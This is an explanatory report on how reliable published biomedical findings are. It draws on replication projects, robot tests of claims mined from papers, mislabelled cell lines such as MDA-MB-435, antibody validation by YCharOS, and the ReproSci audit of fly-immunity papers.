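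Laboratories completed 143 repeats of 56 experiments. A committee that had not seen the results reviewed how each repeat was done and rejected 53, mostly because the laboratory had departed from its protocol, misjudged what counted as an independent sample, or used too few samples. This left 90 valid repeats of 45 experiments.

| Criterion | Experiments that passed |
|---|---|
| Pooled repeats significant in the original direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |
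| At least half of the repeats significant in that direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Pooled estimate inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| At least half of the laboratories judged their repeat a success | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| Original estimate inside the 95% prediction interval of the repeats | 17 of 39 (44%) |

The interview's range of 15% to 45% dates from before the team found and corrected errors in its data. The laboratories' own judgement was among the most lenient criteria, partly because many laboratories accepted any effect in the right direction.

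The typical original experiment reported that one group was 80% higher than the other. In the repeats, the typical difference in the same direction was 8%. The effect shrank in 41 of the 45 experiments. These percentages compare group averages without dividing by the variation within groups, so noisier measurements cannot explain the drop as they might for the cancer experiments. Some shrinkage was inevitable, however, because the team selected only comparisons that were significant the first time.

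The organisers had planned for the repeats to have a 95% chance of detecting the original effect, but results within a group usually varied much more than the original papers had reported, especially for RT-PCR. Either the new laboratories controlled their experiments less well or the papers had understated the variation, for example by leaving out awkward samples. Many repeats therefore had less power than planned and could have missed real effects.

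To check whether low power explained the failures, the team looked separately at the 35 experiments in which the pooled repeats had at least 80% power. The share that was significant in the original direction rose from 20% to 26%, but the share that passed the prediction-interval test fell from 44% to 38%. Low power therefore caused some of the failures but does not explain most of them. Careless work that the committee caught does not explain them either, because the repeats it rejected succeeded about as often as the ones it accepted.

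A failed replication in this project counts against only one comparison in a paper. The first significant comparison in a paper often came from a preliminary experiment or a low dose, and the main conclusion might hold without it.

### What the gaps between laboratories suggest about unstated conditions

Because most of the experiments were repeated in several laboratories, the Brazilian team, unlike the cancer project, could test whether the original laboratory was just one more laboratory with its own unrecorded conditions. If it was, its result should differ from the repeats by about as much as the repeats differ from each other.

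The original results differed from the repeats more than the repeats differed from each other. The team expressed each gap as the ratio of the larger effect to the smaller, and the gap between an original and a repeat was typically about 1.2 times the gap between two repeats. The pattern was clearest for the maze, where the figure was 1.55. For the MTT assay it was 1.12, too close to 1 to distinguish from chance.

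So published results had something in common that the repeats lacked. The obvious candidate is selection, since only the original scientists could choose which result to publish. Unstated conditions would produce the same pattern only if the repeating laboratories tended to miss the same condition. That is possible, because they all worked from the same incomplete description and the organisers bought many of their materials. For example, if a paper omitted that its rats were housed alone, all three laboratories might have housed them in groups.

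The differences among the repeats give more support to those who defend the original researchers. The laboratories doing the repeats did not know the published result and had no reason to want a particular answer, yet they often disagreed widely. In the eLife interview, the organisers say they had expected flexible analysis and publication bias to be the main problems, as in psychology, but came to attribute part of the failure to the technical complexity of the experiments. Laboratories departed from their own registered protocols in 95% of the repeats, often because cells or animals did not behave as expected. In one experiment, a step in the organisers' draft gave a drug concentration a thousand times too low. Two of the three laboratories noticed, and the committee rejected the third laboratory's repeat.

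The organisers distinguish a "one-shot" repeat, which follows a plan fixed in advance, from a "best-shot" repeat, in which the laboratory adjusts its method over several attempts. They think one-shot repeats like their own probably underestimate how many findings can be replicated, while best-shot repeats can overestimate the number.

Experimental conditions that papers leave unstated explain part of the variation in results, but not why effects were smaller when repeated in both projects. Laboratories still differed enough that anyone planning an experiment should expect a true effect to vary from one laboratory to another.

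### Testing single sentences by robot

In both projects, people had to work out from each paper how to repeat its experiments. A system trained on the literature may learn a much simpler statement, such as "curcumin lowers the activity of gene X", without the cells, dose or timing. The study by Roper and colleagues comes closest to measuring how reliable such statements are.

The researchers started with the roughly 36,000 statements that their software had extracted from 12,260 breast-cancer papers. They kept those that linked a gene known to matter in breast cancer to a compound that was easy to buy and was either a cancer drug or a common dietary supplement. This left 74 statements that a particular compound raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene.

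To test the statements, the researchers used Eve, a laboratory robot built to run experiments with little human help. Eve exposed two common breast-cancer cell lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231, to each compound for 24 hours and measured the gene's activity. Two teams ran the tests months apart in the same laboratory. They used almost the same procedure for every statement and did not try to copy the original experiments. The tests therefore showed whether a statement held when someone acted on it in a standard way, which is also how a planner might use it.

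For 43 of the 74 statements, at least one team found a statistically significant change in at least one cell line. Roper and colleagues call these "repeatable", which is misleading because the change could be in either direction. They confirmed the direction in 22 cases, six in the same cell line as in the paper (which they call "reproducible") and 16 in a different line ("robust"). One statement, that the drug vorinostat lowers the activity of the gene *CCND1*, is in both groups, so the 22 cases cover 21 statements, or 28% of the 74.

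In another 13 of the 43 cases, the change was significant but opposite to the one human readers found in the paper. For example, a paper reported that the drug doxorubicin raises the activity of the gene *p21*, but in Eve's test the activity fell. The remaining cases are hard to classify, for instance because the paper did not contain the claim or reported different effects at different doses. Without them, the paper had the right direction in 21 of 34 cases, or 62%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 76%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

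Two of the software's mistakes show how easily a claim about the direction of an effect can be right by luck. The software extracted claims that the compound silibinin lowers the activity of the genes *PTEN* and *uPA*, but human readers could not find these claims in the papers. Eve's tests still found both effects, which Roper and colleagues describe as serendipitous discoveries. The effects may be real, but a made-up statement about a gene that responds to the compound will have the right direction about half the time.

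A statement that Eve did not confirm may still be true. The robot used only one concentration and one time point, and cell lines with the same name can differ between laboratories. Some papers had measured a protein, whereas Eve measured the activity of the gene that encodes it, and the two do not always change together. A drug that acts through the oestrogen receptor should have little effect in MDA-MB-231 cells, which lack it. Most of these are conditions that a paper states but that are lost when a single sentence is taken from it. A system that keeps track of them should do better than these figures suggest.

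### Fifty thousand claims, judged by direction

The Eve study covered only 74 statements, too few to give a precise rate. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 claims of the same type without running new experiments. They took the claims from a database in which curators record what papers report about drugs and genes. They compared each claim with data from a large American programme in which robots had exposed many kinds of human cells to thousands of compounds.

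The test was only whether the gene's activity had changed in the direction that the paper claimed. The directions matched for 55.6% of the claims, against 50.3% with randomly shuffled robot data. Many compounds had no consistent effect across cells and doses. The match rate was 60.4% for the 41% of claims where the robot data showed a consistent effect. For the others it was 52.2%, only slightly better than chance.

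The published findings agreed with each other far more than this. About 93% of them supported the claimed direction, but most claims came from a single paper, so there was no other paper to contradict them. A system that judged the claims by how rarely papers contradict them would be much too confident.

These figures probably understate how often the papers are right. For each claim, Danchev and colleagues combined robot results from different cells, doses and times, so an effect that was real in liver cells could disappear in the average. The robot data also contain errors. If their direction is right only 80% of the time, a match of 60% would mean that the papers are right about two-thirds of the time. The result is still far below the cancer project's 79%, most likely because the cancer project copied the original conditions as closely as it could, while the robot programme ignored them.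 A claim seems to lose much of its value when it is separated from the experiment behind it.

### What a failed repeat says about a claim

A planner that finds a failed replication in the literature should lower its confidence in the claim, but how much depends on the replication's statistical power. The cancer project aimed for at least 80% power to detect the published effect. If the true effect is half as large, a mild reduction compared with the project's own results, the power falls to about 29%, and the replication will miss a real effect more than two times out of three.

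Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is false, a repeat has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the claimed direction. The table shows how the outcome of the repeat should change that 50%.

| True effect, if there is one | Chance that the claim is true after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| As large as published (power 80%) | 97% | 17% |
| Half as large as published (power 29%) | 92% | 42% |

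A successful repeat is strong evidence for a finding even if the published effect size was exaggerated, but a failed repeat is strong evidence against it only if the published size was about right, which it usually isn't. A planner that treats every failed repeat as a refutation will therefore discard many claims that are true but exaggerated.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reaches a similar conclusion about the social sciences, where a large project had repeated 274 effects. No method could reliably show whether a finding had replicated from one original experiment and one repeat of typical size. Pooling the two experiments while correcting for bias in the original gave nearly unbiased estimates of the effect, which were much closer to the repeat's estimates than to the original's. A planner that has both results should therefore rely mostly on the repeat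 to estimate the effect's size.

The scientists who ran the cancer project are just as cautious about their own results, claiming after years of work "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings". A successful replication doesn't settle the causal claim either, as the case of the GPR21 mice shows.

### Direction and size in a plan

Some decisions depend only on the direction of an effect. To choose between blocking protein K and boosting it, a planner needs to know only which one slows cartilage loss. For the cancer papers, repeats under similar conditions gave an effect in the same direction 79% of the time. If each of the five claims in the knee plan independently had a 79% chance of being right about direction, all five would be right 31% of the time. If the plan needed each effect to be strong enough for a repeat to detect, and each had a 43% chance of that, the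 chance for all five would be 1.5%.

Most decisions about drugs eventually depend on the size of the effect. Suppose the paper on compound C reports that cartilage was 30% thicker in treated mice, and patients would notice a benefit only above 10%. If the real effect is 85% smaller than published, the gain is 4.5%. C would still thicken cartilage, as the paper claimed, but a trial based on that claim would fail.

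In studies of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, some reported drug effects seem to have disappeared altogether on retesting. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* describes how the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs that earlier research had reported slowed the disease in the same mouse model. None of them worked. Eight had already failed in clinical trials involving thousands of patients.

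Published effect sizes give some indication of which of two effects is larger, but not enough to choose confidently between drugs with similar results. In the cancer project, larger original effects tended to be larger in the repeats too, with a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order. In Brazil the correlation was 0.35. Cutting every published effect by 85% would not correct the ranking. It would also understate the 13 cancer effects that passed all five criteria, and still overstate those that were never there.

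## Mislabelled cell lines and faulty antibodies

The cancer project and the Brazilian initiative tested whether findings vanish or shrink when other laboratories repeat the experiment. Some false claims would pass that test every time because every laboratory uses the same faulty material under the same name. Averaging many papers removes errors that differ from paper to paper, so it helps a planner less when the papers share more of their errors. The best-documented shared errors come from mislabelled cell lines and from antibodies that bind the wrong protein.

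### How one cell line replaces another

A cell line is a population of cells, descended from one tissue sample, that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Scientists freeze these cells, share them with colleagues and buy them from cell banks. Many lines look similar under a microscope, so scientists mostly rely on labels to tell them apart.

A cell line can be mislabelled because someone swaps two labels, or because cells from another line get into the dish and gradually replace the original ones. Suppose a pipette carries one cell of a fast-growing line into a dish of a million slower ones. If the original cells double every 48 hours and the contaminating cells every 24 hours, the ratio of contaminating to original cells doubles every two days. Whenever the dish fills up, a technician moves a small sample to a new dish, which leaves the proportions roughly as they were. If the contaminating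 cells survive these transfers, they will be as common as the original cells after about 40 days and make up 99% of the dish two weeks later. If the technician then freezes some cells and posts them to colleagues, the colleagues will receive the contaminating line under the old name.

The most common contaminant is HeLa, a line grown from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks in 1951. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, a 2026 review, says that laboratories in the early years sent each other cells informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper. In 1967 Stanley Gartler reported that HeLa had taken over the cultures of 18 other lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later raised the count to more than 40. Many colleagues disbelieved and resented both men.

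The public *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026), kept by the International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), contains 608 lines, 560 of which have no known authentic stock. HeLa is the contaminant in 145 entries. In 73 cases the cells come from a different species.

Mycoplasmas, which are very small bacteria, cause another kind of contamination. They can change the cells' behaviour without clouding the culture, and detecting them requires a separate test because a DNA profile of the human cells will not reveal them. An infection usually affects one laboratory's stock for a time, so readers cannot identify it by checking the cell line's name in a register.

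### The case of MDA-MB-435

In January 1976 scientists at the MD Anderson Hospital in Texas began growing cells from a 31-year-old woman with breast cancer. The line, MDA-MB-435, became a popular model of how breast cancer spreads because it grows fast and forms new tumours in mice. In 1992 the US National Cancer Institute added the line, labelled as breast cancer, to the panel of 60 it uses to screen cancer drugs.

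Doubts that MDA-MB-435 cells came from breast cancer began in 2000, when a survey of gene activity showed that they resembled melanoma, a skin cancer. Other scientists replied that the cells could also produce proteins typical of breast tissue, and that cancer cells sometimes switch on genes normally active in other tissues. *Density-dependent lineage instability of MDA-MB-435 breast cancer cells* describes the evidence for melanoma but still calls them breast cancer cells in its title. Gene activity could not settle where the cells came from, because it changes with growing conditions.

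DNA profiling is more reliable because it doesn't depend on which genes are active. Human DNA contains short tandem repeats, places where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. Everyone inherits one copy of each place from each parent, so has one or two different repeat counts there. Laboratories compare the counts at about 15 of these places and add a marker for the X and Y chromosomes.

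These profiles showed that MDA-MB-435 and M14, a melanoma line from Los Angeles, came from the same person, but not who that person was. In 2009 a letter pointed out that the M14 patient was a man, whereas the cells had two X chromosomes. The letter suggested that M14 might be the mislabelled line, which would make both lines breast cancer. This was a sensible inference from the published record, and other papers had cited the letter 159 times by July 2017.

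Korch, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA‐MB‐435*, settled the dispute with old samples. A repository founded by the surgeon who had started M14 still held two vials of its cells frozen on 2 December 1975, seven weeks before anyone grew MDA-MB-435, so MDA-MB-435 could not have contaminated them. The repository also had blood serum taken in 1973 from the man whose tumour produced M14. The table gives the repeat counts at four of the DNA sites and the sex marker. MDA-MB-435S is a variant of the disputed line that its originator deposited in 1982.

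| Place in the DNA | Melanoma patient's serum, 1973 | M14, frozen in 1975 | MDA-MB-435S |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH01 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| D18S51 | 13, 17 | 13, 17 | 13, 17 |
| D5S818 | 11, 12 | 11, 12 | 12 |
| CSF1PO | 11 | 11 | 11, 12 |
| Sex marker | X, Y | X | X |

The profiles don't have to be identical to match, because cells lose and occasionally gain variants over years of growth. Across all 16 places, the serum had 30 variants and MDA-MB-435S had 24, and they shared 23. The usual score is twice the number of shared variants divided by the sum of the two totals, which gives 46/54, or 85%. For M14 it was 93%. Korch and colleagues also collected 29 profiles of MDA-MB-435 and related lines from their own tests and from other papers, and every one matched the man with melanoma.

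The letter's mistake concerned the sex chromosomes. M14 had lost most of its Y chromosome, except for a fragment attached to chromosome 22, and had apparently duplicated its X. Such loss is common. In a study of 1,843 human cell lines, 331 of those recorded as male lacked the usual Y marker.

Nobody knows exactly how the swap happened. The two laboratories published a paper together in 1979, so each may have had the other's cells. According to the 1982 deposit record, the cells had resembled the original tumour until a faster-growing, spindle-shaped cell appeared. Korch and colleagues think this was probably M14 taking over.

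The name MDA-MB-435 appears in the title or abstract of 1,205 papers published up to 2016. In the last four of those years, 56% of the papers still described the cells as breast cancer, although evidence that they were melanoma cells had been in print for over a decade. A paper reporting that a drug stops these cells from spreading may be accurate about the cells, and another laboratory would probably get the same result, but the experiment provides no direct evidence about breast cancer.

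### How many papers the wrong cells have reached

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, tried to count the affected papers. They took the 451 lines then on the register with no authentic stock, searched for papers that named one in the title, abstract or keywords or cited the paper that first described it, and found 32,755. The search missed papers that mention a line only in the methods section, and it excluded some lines with ambiguous names, such as "OF". In a random check, about 6.5% of the papers had been included wrongly.

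This is a little under 0.8% of all papers on cells, but scientists had cited the affected papers more than 500,000 times, excluding self-citations, and Horbach and Halffman estimate that papers citing them make up roughly 10% of the field. Many of those citations will be harmless, because some experiments need only a human cell of any kind, and an author may cite a paper for its method.

Researchers also keep using false names after the errors are exposed. JCA-1, supposedly a prostate cancer line, turned out in 2001 to be bladder cancer. Horbach and Halffman found 18 later papers connected with it, and the authors showed awareness of the problem in only three. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports that papers using eight lines contaminated with HeLa, and citations to those papers, kept increasing after the contamination was announced. A scientist who picks a cell line from earlier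 papers will copy the label along with the method, and journals rarely attach corrections to the old papers.

Mislabelling can also make two samples of the same cell line look like different lines. ALVA-31, another prostate cancer line, turned out to be identical to PC-3. One team that had used ALVA-31 extended its work to other prostate cells, including PC-3, "to exclude a cell type-specific effect". *The ghosts of HeLa* points out that the team was comparing a line with itself. The PC-3 work would have looked to a reader like a conceptual check in different cells, but it was closer to a repeat of the original experiment.

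Mislabelling can affect an entire specialty. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* tested six widely used cell lines labelled as adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer of the glands, and found that none came from a patient with that cancer. Three were HeLa, one was bladder cancer, one was from a mouse and one from a rat. A finding that held in all three HeLa cultures would seem to hold in three patients' tumours, even though all HeLa cells come from one patient.

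### A clean, repeatable and wrong result

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular target. Animals make antibodies to fight infection, and scientists buy them to find one protein among the thousands in a cell. In a western blot, scientists separate a sample's proteins by size and use the antibody to mark its target as a band. In immunoprecipitation, the antibody pulls the target out of the mixture. In immunofluorescence, it makes the target glow under a microscope, which shows where the protein is in the cell.

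Suppose a company sells an antibody for protein K that binds protein Q, which is about the same size. A scientist treats cartilage cells with compound C, runs a western blot and sees the band fade. She concludes that C lowers the level of K, when it has actually lowered Q. The blot looks excellent, with a single sharp band at the expected size that fades further as the dose rises, and it looks the same in every repeat. Another laboratory that orders the same catalogue number will get the same result, and using more samples will only make the p-value smaller.

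Biddle, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples*, surveyed 107 researchers about how they choose antibodies. Seventy percent rated a single band at the right size as important evidence, while 64% said the same of tests on cells that lack the target or have less of it. But such a band is weak evidence unless the scientist has also run one of these tests.

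YCharOS, a partnership of academic scientists and antibody manufacturers, uses this control routinely. Its scientists test each antibody on a cell line that makes the target protein and on a copy of that line in which they have deleted the protein's gene. A good antibody gives a signal in the ordinary cells but not in the edited ones. If a signal remains in the edited cells, the antibody is binding something else. For immunofluorescence, they mix both kinds of cell in one dish, so that differences in how separate dishes were stained cannot explain the result.

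In *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*, Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 614 commercial antibodies for 65 human proteins. More than half failed in at least one of the three uses. The team then searched for papers that had used the tested antibodies.

| Use | Antibodies sold for this use that passed | Papers found | Papers that used an antibody that failed |
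|---|---|---|---|
| Western blot | 44% of 578 | 2,010 | 31% |
| Immunoprecipitation | 58% of 143 | 105 | 35% |
| Immunofluorescence | 39% of 293 | 548 | 22% |

Some of the antibodies that failed in the first column did detect their target. For western blots, 35% of the antibodies detected the right protein but also bound others, and 21% did not detect it at all. An antibody that marks two proteins of different sizes can still be usable, because a careful scientist will look only at the right band.

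An antibody that failed might still work under other conditions, since YCharOS uses one standard protocol for each use and many laboratories adjust theirs to the protein. *A guide to selecting high-performing renewable antibodies for KIF5A (Q12840)*, one of the group's 2026 reports, states that it does not repeat the experiments on separately grown cells. But the manufacturers, who had a financial reason to object, often accepted the results. Of the 409 antibodies whose test results conflicted with the companies' recommendations, the companies withdrew 73 from sale and changed their advice on 153.

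Ayoubi, MacDougall and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *A validated antibody toolbox for ALS research*. They tested 303 antibodies for 33 proteins linked to the nerve disease ALS, a set that partly overlaps with the earlier one. In western blots, 80% detected their target, but only 44% of those tested could pull it out of a mixture and 46% stained it specifically in cells. The group had previously shown that widely used antibodies against C9orf72, one of the most studied ALS proteins, were not specific.

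Of the original 614 antibodies, 97 had failed in every use tested. Biddle and colleagues found 785 papers that had used 35 of these. Of the 760 papers they could assess, 640 presented no evidence that the antibody worked. The other 120 presented some, but only 20 reported the strictest kind, a test on material without the target. In 15 of those 20, the material was mouse tissue, whereas YCharOS had tested the antibodies on human proteins. An antibody can fail on the human version of a protein and work on the mouse version, so a planner would be wrong to dismiss all 785 papers.

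### A ceiling on what averaging can do

Suppose a shared fault makes every paper on one claim in five wrong. On the other claims, each paper has a 60% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. If a reader sides with the majority of 25 papers on each claim, 68% of the reader's conclusions will be right. With 101 papers per claim, 78% will be right. Adding more papers can't raise this above 80%, because all the papers on the remaining fifth of claims are wrong.

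The limit is a little higher if some faulty experiments give the right answer by luck, as when protein Q responds to compound C in the same direction as K would have. If that happens half the time, the limit is 90%. In both cases, a reader who assumes that the papers are independent will be too confident. They will be almost sure of any claim on which a hundred papers agree, even a false one.

Complete agreement among papers can be a warning. If 25 independent papers each had a 60% chance of being right, they would all agree only about three times in a million. A reader who finds that individually weak papers all agree should suspect a common cause. It could be a strong real effect, a shared reagent, or a reluctance to publish contrary results, and the agreement alone cannot show which.

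The rate of one in five is an assumption. In the YCharOS searches, between 22% and 35% of the papers used an antibody that had failed, but an antibody may appear in a minor figure that the main claim doesn't need. Papers on the same protein also don't all use the same antibody. Manufacturers supplied YCharOS with more than nine antibodies per protein on average, and if ten laboratories each chose a different bad one, their errors might differ enough to cancel out.

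In practice, researchers' choices of antibody are probably more concentrated than that. In the survey by Biddle and colleagues, 78% of researchers considered their laboratory's previous use of an antibody important, and 56% considered its citations important. Each paper that uses a popular antibody therefore gives the next team another reason to buy it. Nobody seems to have measured how many claims rest entirely on one faulty reagent, and that number would set the ceiling.

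A direct replication with the same antibody repeats the error, and the most careful replicators are the most likely to use the same antibody because they ask the original lab for materials. In the example, a scientist could expose the fault by measuring K without an antibody, for instance by weighing fragments of the protein in a mass spectrometer.

### What a reader can discount without a laboratory

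A shared fault misleads only readers who are unaware of it, which supports the view that a capable reader can correct the literature. Anyone who knows that MDA-MB-435 is a melanoma line can find its name in a paper and treat the result as evidence about melanoma, without running an experiment. One register entry can correct how readers interpret more than a thousand papers, and the data in them remain useful under the right label. Independent errors are harder to correct because a reader has to find each one separately.

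Much of this work is easy to automate. In *Use as Directed?*, Eckmann, Barnett and colleagues (2025) compared 11 programs that check papers for problems with rigour and reporting, including two that search for problematic cell lines. In *Misspellings or “miscellings”*, Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024) manually checked the reagents in 36 recent papers on one small RNA molecule and found that 17% described misidentified cell lines.

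Looking up cell line names in a list of known misidentified lines will not catch every error. *Cell line authentication* describes three years of checks at a journal that asked authors for DNA profiles of their human cells. About 65% of the submissions arrived without valid documents. Of 4,138 cell lines, at least 216 (5.2%) were misidentified, and in 186 of these cases another line had completely replaced the original. Only 126 of the 216 were on record as having no authentic stock, so a reader with the best available list would have missed about four in ten. Some of the rest were presumably authentic elsewhere but misidentified in one laboratory. The name would then be correct in most papers and wrong in a few, and readers could not tell which from the text.

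A reader first has to know which antibody product the scientists used. A company may sell several antibodies for the same protein, so "anti-K antibody" doesn't identify the product, but a catalogue number usually does. A research resource identifier is better still, because this code stays attached to the product in a public registry and other databases can link test results to it. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* found that readers could identify 21.8% of the antibodies in papers from 2014 and 43.3% in papers from 2019. The increase varied widely between journals. At *Cell*, which introduced a structured format for methods, the share rose from 11.1% to 96.7%, while at *PLoS One* it rose only from 22.7% to 32.2%.

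Authors often have the details that their papers leave out. *The Resource Identification Initiative* reports that authors gave enough information to identify roughly 50–60% of their antibodies, organisms and software tools before a pilot project, and 80–90% once editors asked for identifiers. For older papers, though, a planner that has only the text cannot look up more than half of the antibodies.

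Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, found fewer problematic cell lines in papers that used these identifiers. Authors may have discovered problems when they looked up the identifiers, or careful laboratories may be more willing to use them. In either case, identifiers could help readers decide which papers to trust.

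All these checks depend on tests that somebody has already run. Before 2000, a reader of the MDA-MB-435 papers had no published reason to suspect melanoma. In 2009, a reader who reasoned carefully from the record drew the wrong conclusion, which was corrected only by a test of a vial from 1975. The register also grows slowly. ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines Version 14 Release Notes* (2026) list 15 new lines without authentic stock, added over almost two years after members had reviewed the evidence. They also correct an earlier entry, which had listed the line COLO 704 as the contaminant of another line before ICLAC found that COLO 704 was itself mislabelled.

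Most reagents have no such test on record. The Cellosaurus database (2026) lists 168,970 cell lines but has DNA profiles for only 10,073, about 6%. The Only Good Antibodies group at the University of Leicester, which publishes the YCharOS results, counts 1,617 antibodies tested so far, out of roughly 1.6 million on the market. Ayoubi and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing the antibodies for a single protein against edited cells costs about $25,000. Most antibodies earn less than $5,000 in total sales, so their manufacturers have little reason to pay for the test.

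## Whether the literature shows which findings are sound

A register of mislabelled cells or faulty antibodies helps only with materials that somebody has tested. For most published claims, readers have to rely on other signs, such as what later papers found, how large the effect was, or who did the work. If these signs are reliable enough, a planner could use them to sort sound claims from unsound ones before running any experiments. Several teams have compared such signs with the results of testing the claims.

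### Four hundred papers on fly immunity

The immune system of the fruit fly is a small enough subject for a few experts to check most of its early literature. Bruno Lemaitre, an immunologist at the Swiss university EPFL, started a project called ReproSci to do this. According to EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, he and his team spent six years on 400 papers from 1959 to 2011. They identified the papers' 1,006 major claims and searched other publications for evidence for or against each one. They called a claim "unchallenged" if nobody had published any such evidence. Several laboratories then tested 45 of these unchallenged claims.

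| Verdict | From the literature alone | After the 45 laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 603 (60%) | 610 (61%) |
| Partly verified, or conflicting evidence | 87 (9%) | 87 (9%) |
| Challenged | 31 (3%) | 69 (7%) |
| Untested | 285 (28%) | 240 (24%) |

In *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, Lemaitre and colleagues conclude that the field is mostly sound. Of the 721 claims that other papers had addressed, 603 (84%) fully held up, usually with evidence from an independent laboratory. The cancer and Brazilian projects confirmed a much smaller share. Fly biologists have powerful genetic tools, share their flies freely and have little commercial stake in the results, so their field may be more reliable than most. But the comparison also favors the fly work because the other projects ran new experiments, whereas most of the ReproSci verdicts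 come from published papers, and scientists are more likely to publish a confirmation than a failure.

The laboratory tests went much worse, with 38 of the 45 claims failing. The team had chosen 31 of the claims because they looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. It had chosen the other 14 because they were easy to test, and seven of those failed.

Both sides of the dispute can use these numbers. The 31 failures suggest that a well-informed reader can pick out false claims that no published paper has contradicted. The 14 easy tests suggest that such a reader also misses many, since half of these claims failed without having aroused suspicion. (With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.)

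A rough calculation shows how many false claims the experts may have missed. Of the 240 untested claims, they considered 22 inconsistent with current knowledge and 111 consistent with it, and could not classify the other 107. Suppose the 22 are all false, the 111 are all true, and half of the 107 are false, the same proportion as among the easy ones. The experts would then have suspected 53 of about 114 false claims, or 47%. If half of the 111 are also false, the share falls to 31%. In either case, the experts would have done no better than the reader in the earlier example, who caught half of the false claims and still had a five-claim plan that was unlikely to work.

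### Where the suspicion came from

Some of the reasons for doubt had been published. One paper claimed that the gene *wntD* restrains part of the immune response in adult flies. A program could have noticed from public data that the gene is strongly active in early embryos but not in adults. ReproSci's scientists tested new mutant flies without the gene and found no sign of the reported effect.

Lemaitre and colleagues also had unpublished grounds for suspecting many of the claims, because people in the field had told each other that they could not get the same result. A system trained on the literature has no access to such conversations, so the score of 31 out of 31 partly reflects information that the system would not have.

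Some errors were also hard to spot because sound and unsound claims came from the same work. One team silenced genes in flies and reported that five genes help to switch on an immune pathway called Toll. Later studies confirmed the role of two. ReproSci's scientists deleted the other three and found that flies could activate the pathway without them, although one of the three may still have a minor role. Early versions of the silencing technique often affected other genes by accident, but a reader who distrusted the technique for that reason would have doubted all five findings equally.

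### Limits of the fly study

The tests were conceptual replications, so a failure counts against the claim but not necessarily against the original observation. For example, a 2002 paper reported that an immune gene was unusually active in flies with a weakened enzyme for digesting DNA, and concluded that DNA triggers the flies' immune system. ReproSci's scientists took the original flies and replaced one chromosome by breeding. The effect disappeared, and it was also absent in flies that lacked the enzyme altogether, so something else on the original chromosome had probably caused it. As with the GPR21 mice, a direct replication would have missed the error.

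Two people assessed the claims, and one of them, Lemaitre, had a stake in the outcome because he had co-written 44 of the 400 papers. The team concedes that its initial suspicion may have biased the results. One reviewer of the companion paper, *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity*, complained that the paper challenged a point the original authors never made. The team invited corrections on a public website and has changed the status of only three claims in response. That is reassuring, though many laboratory heads were reluctant to reopen old cases or had no interest in them.

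Another reviewer suggested that the gap between 84% and 16% may exist because scientists who expect to confirm a known result tend to find it, and because confirmations are easier to publish. If so, some of the verified claims are false. Lemaitre replied that he still believes most of the verified claims are solid, but he added this possibility to the paper. Settling the question would require new tests of a random sample of those claims, which nobody has run.

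Lemaitre and colleagues estimate that 10% to 20% of all claims would fail. The lower part of that range holds only if most of the untested claims that fit current knowledge are true. If half of all 240 remaining untested claims are false, the overall share is about 19%.

### Prestige, forecasts and effect size

In the fly study, the team challenged claims from top universities and journals more often than others, although many readers trust such papers more. It challenged 15.8% of claims from the world's top 50 universities, compared with 3.9% from institutions outside the university ranking, such as hospitals and research institutes. It challenged 12.9% of claims in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, compared with 5.8% in low-impact journals. After adjustment for other factors, a claim from a top-50 university had 3.7 times the odds of being challenged, with an interval from 1.5 to 9.3. For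 a claim in the three journals, the adjusted odds were 1.75 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance.

Differences in how much attention claims received explain some of this. Claims in low-impact journals were more likely to go untested, and the main analysis grouped untested claims with verified ones, which made obscure work look better than it may be. When the team left out the untested claims at a reviewer's request, the figure for universities fell only slightly, to 3.3. Another problem is that more than half of the challenged claims are ones that the team chose to test, and 26 of the 31 suspicious ones had appeared in prominent journals. The safest reading is that prestige is no reason for extra trust, though it may not be a reason for extra doubt either.

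Track records were less useful than they first appeared. A fifth of the laboratory heads accounted for 94% of the challenged claims, but there were only 69 such claims among 156 laboratory heads, so most heads would have had none even if failures were random. Only three of the scientists who had led the experiments had a record clearly worse than chance would produce.

Forecasts worked better in the Brazilian initiative. Before the repeat experiments began, the organisers asked roughly 70 researchers to predict the results. The researchers saw a summary of each experiment, the original figure and its statistics, and some also got a link to the paper. Their forecasts correlated with the strength of the evidence in the repeats (0.46). Someone who used them to choose the sounder of two experiments would be right about two times in three. Most other predictors were weak. Papers by scientists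 who had published a lot in the previous five years did slightly worse (−0.31), but the organisers tried so many predictors that some weak correlations would have appeared by chance.

These forecasters mostly worked from text and figures, so the published record contains some information about which findings are sound. In *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, Fanelli, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what the forecasters were responding to. They measured, in bits, how much an experiment reveals. If every treated animal falls in the upper half of the results and every untreated one in the lower half, knowing an animal's group provides one bit of information about its result. If only 80% fall on the expected side, it provides 0.28 bits, and if the treatment makes no difference, it provides none. The team then divided the total information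 by the length of a formal description of the experiment.

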